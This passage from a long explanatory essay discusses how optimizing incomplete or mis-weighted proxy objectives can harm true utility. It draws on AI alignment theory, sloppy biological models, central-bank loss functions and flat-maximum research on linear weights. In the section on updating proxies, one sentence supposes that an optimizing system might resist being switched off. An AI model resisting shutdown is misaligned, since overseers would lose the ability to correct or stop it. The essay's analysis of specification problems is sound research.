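Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse omissions without assuming that errors are small. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and true utility rises with each. A resource constraint limits which states are possible, and more of any attribute uses more resources. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. People give the optimizer a proxy that covers only J of the attributes (J < L) and rises with each of those. The optimizer can take any path through the possible states, as long as the proxy approaches its highest attainable value.

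If the optimizer's path converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy covers, which would raise the proxy further.

Their example is a system that recommends content. True utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Their squares can add up to at most 100, and the proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total utility of 16. As the optimizer shifts resources to revenue and engagement quality, true utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

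The loss stays finite in that example. For an unlimited loss, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require compactness, which means that for every utility level u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. A large enough change in any direction must then either violate the constraint or lower utility below u. They prove that this condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. Optimizing any such proxy then pushes true utility to u or below, for any u, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

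The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. Compactness follows if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and each extra unit of an attribute always requires at least some fixed, positive amount of resources.

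For instance, suppose true utility is −e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ, where the attributes a and b can sum to at most 10, and the proxy is a alone. True utility is highest at a = b = 5, where it is about −0.013.

| Lowest possible value of b | True utility after optimizing a |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| −5 | −148 |
| −10 | −22,026 |

The proxy is equally wrong in all three rows, but the damage differs because the optimizer can push the omitted attribute further down in some rows than in others.

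### Does compactness explain why proxies fail?

The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong.

Neth shows that compactness is too weak a condition with an example in which true utility is x + y, resources are limited by 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below zero. The best state has both attributes at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. Maximizing the proxy, x alone, raises x to about 4.25 and reduces y to zero, for a utility of 4.25. That is a loss of 1.75 if both attributes started at 3, but a gain of 0.25 if both started at 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off.

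This objection undermines the claim in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's introduction that, under their conditions, optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off, whatever the starting point. It doesn't refute their theorem, which is narrower because it makes the loss depend on how far omitted attributes can fall.

Neth argues that compactness is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. With such a function, every state that satisfies the resource constraint is at least as good as the bound, and those states extend without limit. Neth compresses x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function, so compactness fails. The best state is the same as before, and maximizing x still reduces y to zero.

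The two papers address different questions. A utility function with a minimum cannot fall without limit, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell must exclude such functions to get unlimited losses. But a loss can be ruinous without being unlimited, so compactness is the wrong test for harm in general.

Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that, in every best possible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. The optimizer reduces every omitted attribute to its minimum, so it cannot reach a best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's world. Optimization must then eventually leave people worse off than they are now.

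These conditions correctly allow for harmless omissions. If true utility is x + 2y, and x + y can be at most 5, then y gives twice as much utility as x for the same resources. Optimizing a proxy that includes only y therefore leads to the true optimum, where x is at its minimum.

Actual Balance explains little, since it comes close to assuming the harm it predicts. But it is easier to apply than compactness, because a designer can list what the proxy omits and consider whether the world would be worse than it is today if one of those things fell to its minimum, whatever people gained in return.

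Neither condition measures the size of the loss. Neth counts the compressed utility function as a case of proxy failure like the original one, even though true utility falls only from about 0.999 to 0.986 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neth does define two measures of size, one relative to the best state and one relative to the starting state. The first is the welfare loss, and Neth points out that maximizing true utility is worthwhile if this loss outweighs the burden of learning and measuring true utility.

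All of these results depend on the claim that omitted attributes fall to their minimums, which assumes that each one uses resources the optimizer could use elsewhere. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper remarked that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work". Without these assumptions, an omitted attribute might stay where it is or improve along with the proxy. The results also concern optimization that runs to completion, and don't show how soon the harm begins.

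### Can people update the proxy in time?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant while the optimizer works, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is also a gain in true utility. The other is to let people replace the proxy, or switch the optimizer off, at regular intervals.

Updating alone does not protect against an optimizer that wastes resources. Such an optimizer could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimizer is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only as far as the proxy requires. The proxy should then cover the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the current state, so that any increase in the proxy near that state also increases true utility.

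In the recommender example, revenue and engagement quality start with seven times the sensitivity of diversity and well-being, so they are the right attributes to include. By the time all four attributes equal 5, their sensitivities are also equal, and people should stop the optimizer at that point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the remedies to guarantee that the process reaches the best state in general. At each step, the proxy covers the most and least sensitive attributes, and the optimizer holds all the others constant. In their proof, they also assume that true utility is concave (it has no separate peaks) and that the resource constraint is convex (a mixture of two possible states is also possible).

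A second NeurIPS referee objected that finding the most sensitive attributes requires knowing the true utility function, in which case people could use that function as the objective. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the method needs only a ranking of sensitivities in the current state, and people might be able to supply one without knowing their utility in every possible state. But they would also have to rank the omitted attributes, including any they had never thought of. Neth adds that people usually resort to proxies because they cannot measure some attributes, but the remedy requires them to measure every attribute.

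Holding attributes constant also has drawbacks. The same referee gives the example of a growing tree whose height is not in the proxy. The system would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

Neth considers a more modest policy of stopping when true utility begins to fall, looking for a better proxy and starting again. This policy is not guaranteed to reach the best state, but it needs much less information than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method, because people would need to know only whether things are getting better or worse. Even that can be hard to judge if the harm appears late or has other possible causes, and a system might resist being switched off.

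### Including every attribute is not enough

Neth notes that a proxy can also include every attribute but weight them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues study such proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). Their proxies increase with every attribute, as true utility does, but the rates of trade-off between attributes can differ from those in true utility.

Such a proxy guarantees little more than that the optimizer ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. When the set of possible states is bounded, Cross and colleagues prove that for every point on the frontier, however bad, some proxy of this kind leads the optimizer there. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant and is supposed to value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it serves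 as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody.

The theorem shows that such proxies exist but not how likely they are. Estimating that would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces, and the model does not include one.

The shape of the frontier also affects how much harm a wrong trade-off does. Cross and colleagues mention a true utility of 2a + b and a proxy of a + 2b. If the frontier is a quarter circle, optimizing the proxy loses 20% of the best attainable utility. If the frontier is a straight line that trades a for b one for one, the optimizer chooses only b and loses 50%. Both objectives are linear, so only the curvature of the frontier can stop the optimizer before it reaches an extreme.

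## How uneven is curvature in models that have been measured?

The eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01 in the earlier examples were invented. Most of the evidence about real eigenvalues comes from scientists who fit models with many parameters to data. They look for the parameters that minimize the misfit, usually a sum of squared differences between the model's output and the data. If we treat minus the misfit as true utility, x* is the set of best-fitting parameters and H is the Hessian of the misfit at x*.

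In many such models, the eigenvalues of H span a factor of a million or more. They are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each is smaller than the one before by a similar factor. This spacing is typical of the models that physicists call sloppy.

### Seventeen models of living cells

*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007) examined seventeen published models of processes such as cell division, metabolism and daily rhythms. Each model is a set of differential equations with between about ten and more than two hundred parameters. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues took the published parameter values as the optimum and calculated how much changing them would alter each molecule's concentration over time. They defined the misfit as half the average squared change, with each concentration measured as a fraction of its maximum. They used the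 logarithms of the parameters, so a step of a given size is the same percentage change in any parameter, and the choice of units, such as seconds or hours, doesn't affect the result.

The eigenvalues spanned many powers of ten in every model. In all but one they spanned more than six, so the longest axis of a loss contour was more than 1,000 times as long as the shortest. No gap in the eigenvalues separated important directions from unimportant ones. The eigenvectors also mixed many parameters, so nobody could have written a short list of the parameters that mattered.

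Gutenkunst and colleagues set every rate constant and concentration in one model to 1, and the eigenvalues still covered five powers of ten. The spread in that model therefore wasn't simply due to fast and slow reactions in the same cell.

### Tight predictions from loosely known parameters

That model describes how a line of rat cells responds to growth factors. It has 48 parameters, which an earlier team had fitted to 68 data points from 14 experiments. The fit left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50, yet the model tightly predicted how active a protein called ERK would be after researchers blocked one branch of the signalling network.

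Gutenkunst and colleagues then asked how precisely someone would have to measure each parameter individually to predict ERK activity equally well. Only 24 of the 48 parameters affect this prediction, but all 24 would have to be known to within about 25%. If 23 were known that precisely and the last only to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction would probably be useless. About 18 of the 24 could each make the prediction useless in this way.

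The formula for expected loss, ½ tr(HΣ), explains the difference. Fitting the whole model to data produces an error covariance Σ proportional to H⁻¹. The errors are therefore large only in directions where the misfit is flat, and every direction contributes equally to the loss. Measuring each parameter separately, with the same precision, makes the errors equal in all directions, so the stiffest directions account for nearly all of the loss.

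In a second test, Gutenkunst and colleagues imagined fitting each model to 100 data points per parameter, each with a 10% error. By the quadratic approximation, the fitted curves would typically be off by only 1% of their maximum, whatever the eigenvalues. But in most of the models, many parameters would still have a 95% range whose upper end was more than twice its lower end.

These predictions are tight only under a condition that *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* spells out: they must depend on the same stiff combinations of parameters as the data did. Monsalve-Bravo, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of sloppiness in model simulations*, give a simple example of how the stiff combination can change. The speed of a reaction that depends on an enzyme is

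speed = k·E·S / (M + S)

where S is the concentration of the substance that the enzyme converts, E is the amount of enzyme, k is how fast each enzyme molecule works and M sets where the reaction begins to saturate. If all the data come from high values of S, the speed is close to k·E, so the data determine that product and reveal nothing about M. If all the data come from low values of S, they determine only k·E/M. A scientist who fitted the model at high S could therefore have M badly wrong without noticing, until somebody used the model at low S.

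Prior beliefs can also make a direction look stiff. In one test, Monsalve-Bravo and colleagues combined the data from high S with a confident but wrong belief about M. When they calculated stiffness from the resulting uncertainty, M came out as the stiffest direction, although the data contained no information about it. A designer who estimates curvature from how sure people are about each part of an objective could be misled in the same way.

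### Parameters that compensate for each other

*The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, by Waterfall, Casey and colleagues, uses a mixture of radioactive substances to show where sloppiness comes from. The mixture contains equal amounts of several substances, each of which decays at its own rate. A detector records only the total radiation, which is a sum of exponential curves, and a scientist tries to work out the individual rates from it.

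If one substance decays slightly faster and another slightly slower, the total hardly changes. With the logarithms of the decay rates as parameters and data spaced evenly in the logarithm of time, the entry of H for two substances with rates a and b is, apart from a constant factor, ab/(a + b)². For a mixture of two substances this gives:

| Faster rate divided by slower rate | Eigenvalue when both rates rise together | Eigenvalue when one rises and the other falls | Condition number |
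|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.028 | 17 |
| 1.1 | 0.4994 | 0.0006 | 881 |

The closer the two substances' decay rates are, the better a change in one rate can compensate for an error in the other. A third substance adds a still flatter direction. With rates of 1, 2 and 4, the eigenvalues are about 0.65, 0.09 and 0.006. In the flattest direction, the middle rate falls while the outer two rise by about half as much in percentage terms. For a mixture of twelve real radioactive substances, Waterfall and colleagues found that each eigenvalue was nearly ten times smaller than the one before, and the smallest was 10 billion times smaller than the largest. The model was exactly right and the data were complete, so neither a bad model nor missing data caused this wide range.

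Their general argument has two main assumptions. The first is that the parameters are interchangeable, so swapping any two leaves the output unchanged. The second is that they all lie within a small distance ε of a common centre. The output then depends on the parameters only through the sum of their distances from the centre, the sum of the squares of those distances, the sum of the cubes and so on.

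Nudging a parameter at distance d from the centre changes the first sum by the size of the nudge, the second by 2d times the nudge and the third by 3d² times the nudge. A table of the powers 1, d, d² and so on for every parameter is called a Vandermonde matrix, V. The curvature matrix is H = VᵀAᵀAV, where A describes how the output responds to the sums.

A set of nudges that changes the first sum has its full effect on the output. If the nudges cancel in the first sum, they act only through the later ones, and their effect is smaller by a factor of about ε. Curvature depends on the square of the effect, so it is smaller by about ε². If the nudges also cancel in the second sum, the curvature is smaller by about ε⁴. The eigenvalues therefore shrink as 1, ε², ε⁴ and so on, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

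Waterfall and colleagues based part of the proof on a conjecture about how fast such eigenvalues shrink, which they supported with numerical tests. The upper bound they needed follows from the minimax formula for eigenvalues, a standard theorem, so that step is sound. The assumption that parameters are interchangeable is more doubtful, since a reaction rate and a concentration do different things in a cell. Waterfall and colleagues suggest that real models contain several groups of nearly interchangeable parameters.

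Having many parameters is not enough to make a model sloppy. Waterfall and colleagues fitted a plane with 48 coefficients to 68 random points, and the eigenvalues stayed fairly close together. The choice of parameters matters too. If we fit a cubic curve between 0 and 1 with the coefficients of 1, x, x² and x³ as parameters, the condition number is about 15,500, because the powers of x have such similar shapes that changes in some coefficients can largely offset a change in another. The condition number drops to 1 if we write the same curve as a sum of Legendre polynomials, whose shapes are all distinct.

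### Measuring the spread of predictions instead

A change of parameters can remove sloppiness altogether, so later work measures distances between predictions. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories* treats each possible list of predictions as a point, and the points a model can produce form a surface. Two sets of parameters that lead to nearly the same predictions lie close together on this surface, however different the parameters are. Distances along the surface do not depend on the choice of units or parameters.

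For sloppy models, the surface is longest in one direction, and its widths in the other directions shrink by a roughly constant factor from one to the next. Physicists call this shape a hyperribbon. When the parameters are expressed as logarithms, the square roots of the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix approximate these widths well. The cell models also used logarithms, so their wide spread of eigenvalues is unlikely to be just an effect of the coordinates.

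Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, attribute the shape to the smoothness of the predictions. Suppose a model predicts a quantity at times between −T and T, where T is less than 1, and the prediction is a power series in time with no coefficient larger than 1 in magnitude. Dropping every term from tᴺ onwards changes the prediction by at most Tᴺ/(1 − T). If T is 0.5, the first ten terms determine the whole curve to within 0.002. This holds however many parameters the model has, so if it has ten thousand, most combinations of them can barely change the curve.

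Researchers have found eigenvalues spread evenly over a wide range in a neural network and in models of electrical power systems, a particle accelerator, combustion and the oxidation of meat. These models have little in common apart from many parameters and smooth predictions, though they are not a random sample of scientific models.

Quinn and colleagues also warn that a relatively flat direction may not be flat enough to ignore. The standard model of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, is sloppy, but astronomers' measurements are precise enough to determine all its parameters well. A direction with a millionth of the greatest curvature can still be curved enough that errors along it are too large to tolerate.

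### From fitting data to human welfare

These Hessians describe the curvature of a model's fit to data rather than of people's welfare. But the explanation suggests that true utility should have a similar shape when many settings affect people in only a few ways. People in an office care about the thermostat and the fan dial only for their effects, such as warmth, noise and cost. If an office had ten settings that affected people in only three ways, at least seven independent directions would be flat, because changing the settings in those directions would leave all three effects unchanged. If several settings had similar effects, other directions would be nearly flat.

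If people care about each attribute separately, however, one attribute cannot compensate for another, and the eigenvalues may all be similar. Waterfall and colleagues exclude the equivalent case in science, where a separate experiment isolates each parameter. The biological evidence makes uneven curvature plausible for objectives with many overlapping controls, but gives little reason to expect it for someone who values health, friendship and privacy each for its own sake.

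### The loss function of a central bank

Monetary economics has a case in which economists derived the curvature of welfare itself. They commonly describe a central bank as minimizing

L = π² + λx²

where π is the gap between inflation and its target and x is the output gap, the percentage difference between actual output and what the economy would produce if all prices adjusted at once. The weight λ determines how much the bank cares about output relative to inflation. Many economists simply set it to 1. Woodford (2001), in *Inflation Stabilization and Welfare*, instead derives it from the utility of households, which in this model enjoy consumption, dislike work and do not care about prices as such.

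Woodford expands households' utility to second order around an efficient level of output, where the slope of utility is close to zero. Two terms remain. One is the squared output gap, multiplied by 1/σ + ω, where 1/σ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value and ω is how quickly extra output becomes harder to produce. The other is the variance of log prices across goods, multiplied by θ(1 + ωθ), where θ is the percentage of its sales that a firm loses by raising its price 1%.

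Inflation comes in through this second term. In each quarter, a fraction α of firms keep their old prices. If the general price level is rising, the firms that do adjust charge more than those that don't, and households buy too much of some goods and too little of others. Inflation of π adds α/(1 − α) × π² to the variance of prices, and a fraction α of any variance carries over into the next quarter. Adding up these effects over time, with a discount factor β for each quarter, gives

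λ = [(1 − α)(1 − αβ)/α] × (1/σ + ω) / [θ(1 + ωθ)]

The output gap therefore gets a smaller weight when prices are stickier or customers switch more readily between goods. The standard calibration for the United States gives a weight of λ = 0.048 when inflation is measured as an annual rate. Welfare then curves about 21 times as sharply in inflation as in the output gap, so one percentage point of excess inflation does as much harm as an output gap of about 4.6%. Measuring inflation per quarter instead changes λ to 0.003 and the ratio to 333, although the economy is the same.

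How uneven the curvature is also depends on how firms set prices. Woodford considers another economy in which some prices are fully flexible and firms fix the rest one period ahead. Firms can then build any inflation they expect into their prices, so only unexpected inflation makes prices differ across firms. The objective is therefore completely flat with respect to expected inflation, whereas in the first economy expected inflation reduces welfare as much as any other inflation.

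The derivation requires output without shocks to be nearly efficient, because otherwise utility still has a slope at the point of expansion. Woodford cites an example of the error this can cause. Two households with risky incomes both gain from pooling them, but a careless quadratic approximation can imply that they would be better off not doing so. In a sequel also called *Inflation Stabilization and Welfare*, Benigno and Woodford (2004) extend the method to economies that are inefficient even without shocks.

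### What happens when the bank has the wrong weights?

*Designing a Simple Loss Function for Central Banks* (Debortoli, Kim and colleagues, 2019) studies the same problem that a designer faces when giving an optimizer a proxy. It uses a large model of the US economy, estimated by Smets and Wouters, in which both prices and wages are sticky. A second-order expansion of household utility in this model involves more than 90 variables, but the central bank minimizes a loss function with only two, inflation and the output gap. The paper measures the welfare loss as the extra consumption that households would need in every period to be as well off as under the best feasible policy.

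| Weight on the output gap | Source of the weight | Welfare loss (% of consumption) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.048 | Woodford's calibration | 0.471 |
| 0.25 | The Federal Reserve's dual mandate | 0.140 |
| 1.042 | Best weight in this model | 0.044 |

The second weight comes from a speech in which Janet Yellen, then vice chair of the Federal Reserve, gave inflation and unemployment equal weight. A one-point rise in unemployment typically accompanies a two-point fall in output, so a weight of 1 on squared unemployment becomes ¼ on the squared output gap.

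Weights between 0.5 and 1.5 do about equally well, but the loss rises steeply at low weights. In a simplified example, a rise in costs forces the bank to accept some mixture of inflation and lost output that adds up to 1, and the true weight on lost output is 1. The best response is half of each, for a loss of 0.5. With a weight of 1.5, the bank accepts 0.6 of inflation and 0.4 of lost output, and the loss is 0.52. With a weight of 0.048, it accepts 0.05 of inflation and 0.95 of lost output, and the loss is 0.91. At that low weight, the bank's proxy is too flat in the output gap, so each shock pushes output much too far.

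Part of the disagreement with Woodford comes from different estimates of how the economy behaves. When Debortoli and colleagues put estimates from the larger model into Woodford's formula, the weight rises from 0.048 to 0.87, mainly because customers in the larger model switch between goods much less readily (θ is about 2.6, compared with 7.9), so uneven prices do less harm. With inflation measured at annual rates, welfare then curves almost equally in both directions. Two careful derivations differ by a factor of 18 on the relative curvature of just two variables, which is a reason for caution about any estimate of H for something less well studied.

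The rest of the difference arises partly because the bank's loss function leaves out wages. Households in the larger model also suffer when wages rise unevenly. Stabilizing output helps to stabilize wages, so a higher weight on the output gap partly makes up for the omission. Debortoli and colleagues show how strong this effect can be in a smaller model, where prices and wages respond equally to the output gap. The true weight on the output gap in that model is finite, but the best weight in a loss function without wages is infinite. Copying the true weights into an incomplete proxy can therefore be a mistake.

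Wrong weights do little harm when the goals hardly conflict. Without shocks to firms' and workers' markups, stabilizing inflation also comes close to stabilizing output. Any weight above 0.1 then leads to a loss of about 0.016%.

If a central bank followed the best two-variable loss function, interest rates would have a standard deviation of 9 percentage points around an average of 6.25%. Rates would often have to fall well below zero, which the welfare calculation allows but a real central bank could hardly manage. Adding a penalty for interest-rate swings reduces the standard deviation to just over 2 points but raises the welfare loss from 0.044% to about 0.08%.

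The model simplifies households' utility by assuming that people share the risk of unemployment perfectly, so losing a job does not make one family poorer than its neighbours. Debortoli and colleagues think that a model without this assumption might put even more weight on economic activity.

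## Do exact weights matter, or only the choice and sign of the variables?

In the large model of the US economy, a central bank could put any weight between 0.5 and 1.5 on the output gap and do about equally well. Decision researchers have found the same tolerance in many other problems and call it a flat maximum. If every objective had one, people writing objectives could ignore the exact weights and would only have to choose the right variables and give each the right sign.

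The idea became prominent in psychology through experiments that pay people for accurate judgements. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (von Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) analyses a task in which a person says which of two objects is brighter and earns a cent for each right answer. The best rule is to name the first object whenever the probability that it is brighter exceeds one half. If all probabilities are equally common, this rule earns an average of 0.75 cents. Someone who names the first object only when the probability exceeds three quarters still earns 0.69 cents, about 8% less. Such payments give people little reason to be accurate, and von Winterfeldt and Edwards remark that researchers had rediscovered these flat maxima "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times".

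The 8% figure makes the maximum look flatter than it is, because guessing without looking at the objects already earns 0.5 cents. The poor rule therefore loses a quarter of the gain available from looking at them. Small percentage losses also matter when the stakes are high. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards point out that a 1% loss on a billion-dollar decision is still ten million dollars.

### Predictions with equal and random weights

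The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who compared expert judges with simple formulas. Each formula measures several variables in standard deviations, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Dawes and Corrigan collected five such comparisons in 1974, and *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reprints them. The numbers are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

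| Outcome | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| The same grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
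| Oregon teachers' ratings of their students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

A model of a judge is a weighted sum fitted to that judge's own predictions. The researchers fixed only the signs of the random weights, and a computer drew 10,000 sets of them for each problem. The regression column shows how well weights that were fitted to some of the cases predicted the others.

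The models of the judges did better than the judges in every row. Dawes had thought this was because a model keeps an expert's knowledge and removes the effects of fatigue and boredom. But random weights performed about as well, so the experts' particular weights seemed to add little. Dawes (1972) wrote "I was wrong" in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, but he did not quite give up the old explanation.

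Equal weights also beat regression at predicting grades and teachers' ratings. Dawes explains that regression may need 15 or 20 cases per variable before it does better than equal weights, and the Illinois data had only 90 students for ten variables. The psychiatric data had 861 patients for eleven test scores, and there regression accounted for 21% of the variation in diagnoses, compared with 12% for equal weights. Equal weights therefore succeed partly because better weights are hard to estimate from a small sample.

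The table's five rows are also weaker evidence than they seem. The two rows on Illinois grades describe the same students. In the ellipse task, the experimenters calculated each value from size, eccentricity and greyness with a formula that treats all three alike, so equal weights were almost certain to predict well.

### Why different weights give similar scores

Suppose X and Y are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y then each have a variance of 1² + 2² = 5. Their covariance is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, so they correlate at 4/5, or 0.80, even though the weights are swapped. If X and Y correlate at r, the correlation between the two scores is (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r).

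| Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |
| −0.9 | −0.36 |

Positive correlations help even more when there are many variables. Suppose twenty variables all correlate with one another at 0.5, and the true score gives ten of them a weight of 1 and the other ten a weight of 2. A score with the two weights swapped correlates with the true score at 0.99. Samuel Wilks proved a general result of this kind in 1938. As Wainer (1976) summarizes in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, the result requires every variable to have the right sign and the variables to correlate positively with one another.

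Wainer also gives a formula that explains the flatness. If e is the list of errors in the weights and R is the variables' correlation matrix, the loss of accuracy is eᵀRe. This has the same form as ½ δᵀHδ, with e in place of δ and 2R in place of H. For two variables with correlation r, R has eigenvalue 1 + r for errors that make both weights too large by the same amount, and 1 − r for errors that make one too large and the other too small by the same amount. If the true weights are equal, the first kind of error only rescales the score and leaves the ranking of options unchanged. The second kind changes the ranking. A high positive correlation makes that direction flat, because too much of one variable makes up for too little of the other, while a negative correlation makes it stiff.

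### Wrong signs and missing variables

Even with uncorrelated variables, some mistakes are much more expensive than a wrong weight. Suppose again that the true score is X + 2Y.

| Score used in its place | Correlation with X + 2Y |
|---|---|
| X + Y | 0.95 |
| Y alone | 0.89 |
| 2X + Y | 0.80 |
| −X + 2Y | 0.60 |
| X alone | 0.45 |
| X − 2Y | −0.60 |

Leaving out Y or reversing its sign does far more harm than swapping the weights, but leaving out X, which matters less, does less harm than swapping them. The harm from omitting a variable therefore depends on how much it matters and on whether the other variables can substitute for it.

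Experts are valuable because they know which variables to include and which way each one points. In a study that Dawes describes, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features did. In another study, 27 people recorded how often they made love and how often they argued with their partners. The rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments correlated at 0.40 with their ratings of their happiness together, though neither rate alone was a statistically significant predictor.

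*The robust beauty of improper linear models*, a forum post about Dawes's work, adds that experts tend to choose variables that are similarly important and correlate with one another, which favours equal weights. The study *Improving forecasts using equally weighted predictors* similarly concludes that, for small, noisy data sets with many variables, including all the relevant variables matters more than weighting them well.

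Some researchers regard the flat maximum as a "curse of insensitivity" because it makes good and mediocre models hard to tell apart. Lovie and Lovie defend it in *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986). They argue that if several models predict about equally well, people can choose the one that is cheapest to build and easiest to use. Their examples are credit scoring and predicting sudden infant death. *Applicability of generic linear scoring models in the US credit-union environment* (1996) applies the idea to small lenders, many of which lack the data and money to develop their own scoring models.

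### Ranking every option and choosing one

A lender has to score everyone who applies, so average accuracy across applicants is a sensible measure. An optimizer chooses only one option, and that option can be poor even if the proxy ranks most options well.

*Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (Stillwell and Edwards, 1979) gives an example with eight invented cars that have random scores from 0 to 100 on four attributes. The buyer's true weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Four of the cars are dominated, meaning another car is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. For the other four, scores based on equal weights correlate at 0.90 with the true scores. But equal weights select a car worth 65.1 to the buyer, when the best is worth 78.7, a loss of 17%.

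Removing dominated options leaves the Pareto frontier and changes the correlations between attributes. Among all applicants to a graduate school, high test scores and high grades tend to go together. McClelland (1978) observes in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* that the admissions committee has no trouble with applicants who are strong on both or weak on both. The hard cases are applicants who are strong on one and weak on the other, and among them the correlation is negative.

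Stillwell and Edwards report a simulation that David Seaver ran in 1973, with 1,000 options and five attributes whose true weights were 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1. Scores based on equal weights correlated with the true scores at 0.75 across all the options, but at only 0.51 across the 100 on the frontier. Weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which are inaccurate but in the right order, did much better, with correlations of 0.97 across all the options and 0.96 across those on the frontier.

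McClelland calculates how much utility is lost when such errors affect a choice. If the frontier is a quarter circle and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights lead to an option with 90% of the best attainable utility, and reversed weights lead to one with 60%. Over the whole quarter circle, the equal-weight scores correlate with the true ones at only about 0.35, so the correlation exaggerates the loss here, whereas in the car example it hid the loss.

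As in the example from Cross and colleagues, a wrong weight does more harm on a straighter frontier. Using equal weights when the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4 loses 11% on a nearly straight frontier. On a strongly bowed frontier that includes an option with 92% of the maximum on both attributes, equal weights never lose more than about 8%, whatever the true weights are.

Getting the weights in the right order avoids most of the loss. If the true weight on one of two attributes is 0.25 and the frontier is a quarter circle, any weight from 0.1 to 0.4 gives at least 95% of the best attainable utility. McClelland therefore suggests ranking the attributes by importance and deriving the weights from the ranks, for example 3, 2 and 1 for three attributes. In an evaluation of 24 real cars on eleven attributes, equal weights lost 13% and rank weights lost nothing.

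Equal weights can still succeed when no option dominates another, as with the seven school desegregation plans for Los Angeles that Stillwell and Edwards reanalysed. The evaluation used 144 detailed criteria, and every weighting method, including equal weights, put the same plan first.

### Which bullet should the Denver police use?

In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which they expected to be better at stopping an attacker from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union and other opponents argued that the new bullets would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those criteria.

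The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman gave each criterion the same weight. According to Dawes, the bullet that scored highest had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to cause serious injury or endanger bystanders. The city council accepted it.

Dawes presents the case as a success for equal weights. But he mentions in a footnote that only eight bullets were on the Pareto frontier, so any weighting would have selected one of those eight. The right criteria with the right signs are enough to discard the dominated bullets, and they explain why the new bullet was better than the old one in every respect.

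The weights do determine which bullet on the frontier ranks first. McClelland reanalysed the data on 80 bullets and found that only three could rank first under any weighted sum. Suppose we score stopping power and avoidance of injury from 0 to 1.

| Stopping power | Avoidance of injury | Weight on stopping power for which this bullet wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Below 0.33 |
| 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.33 to 0.54 |
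| 1 | 0 | Above 0.54 |

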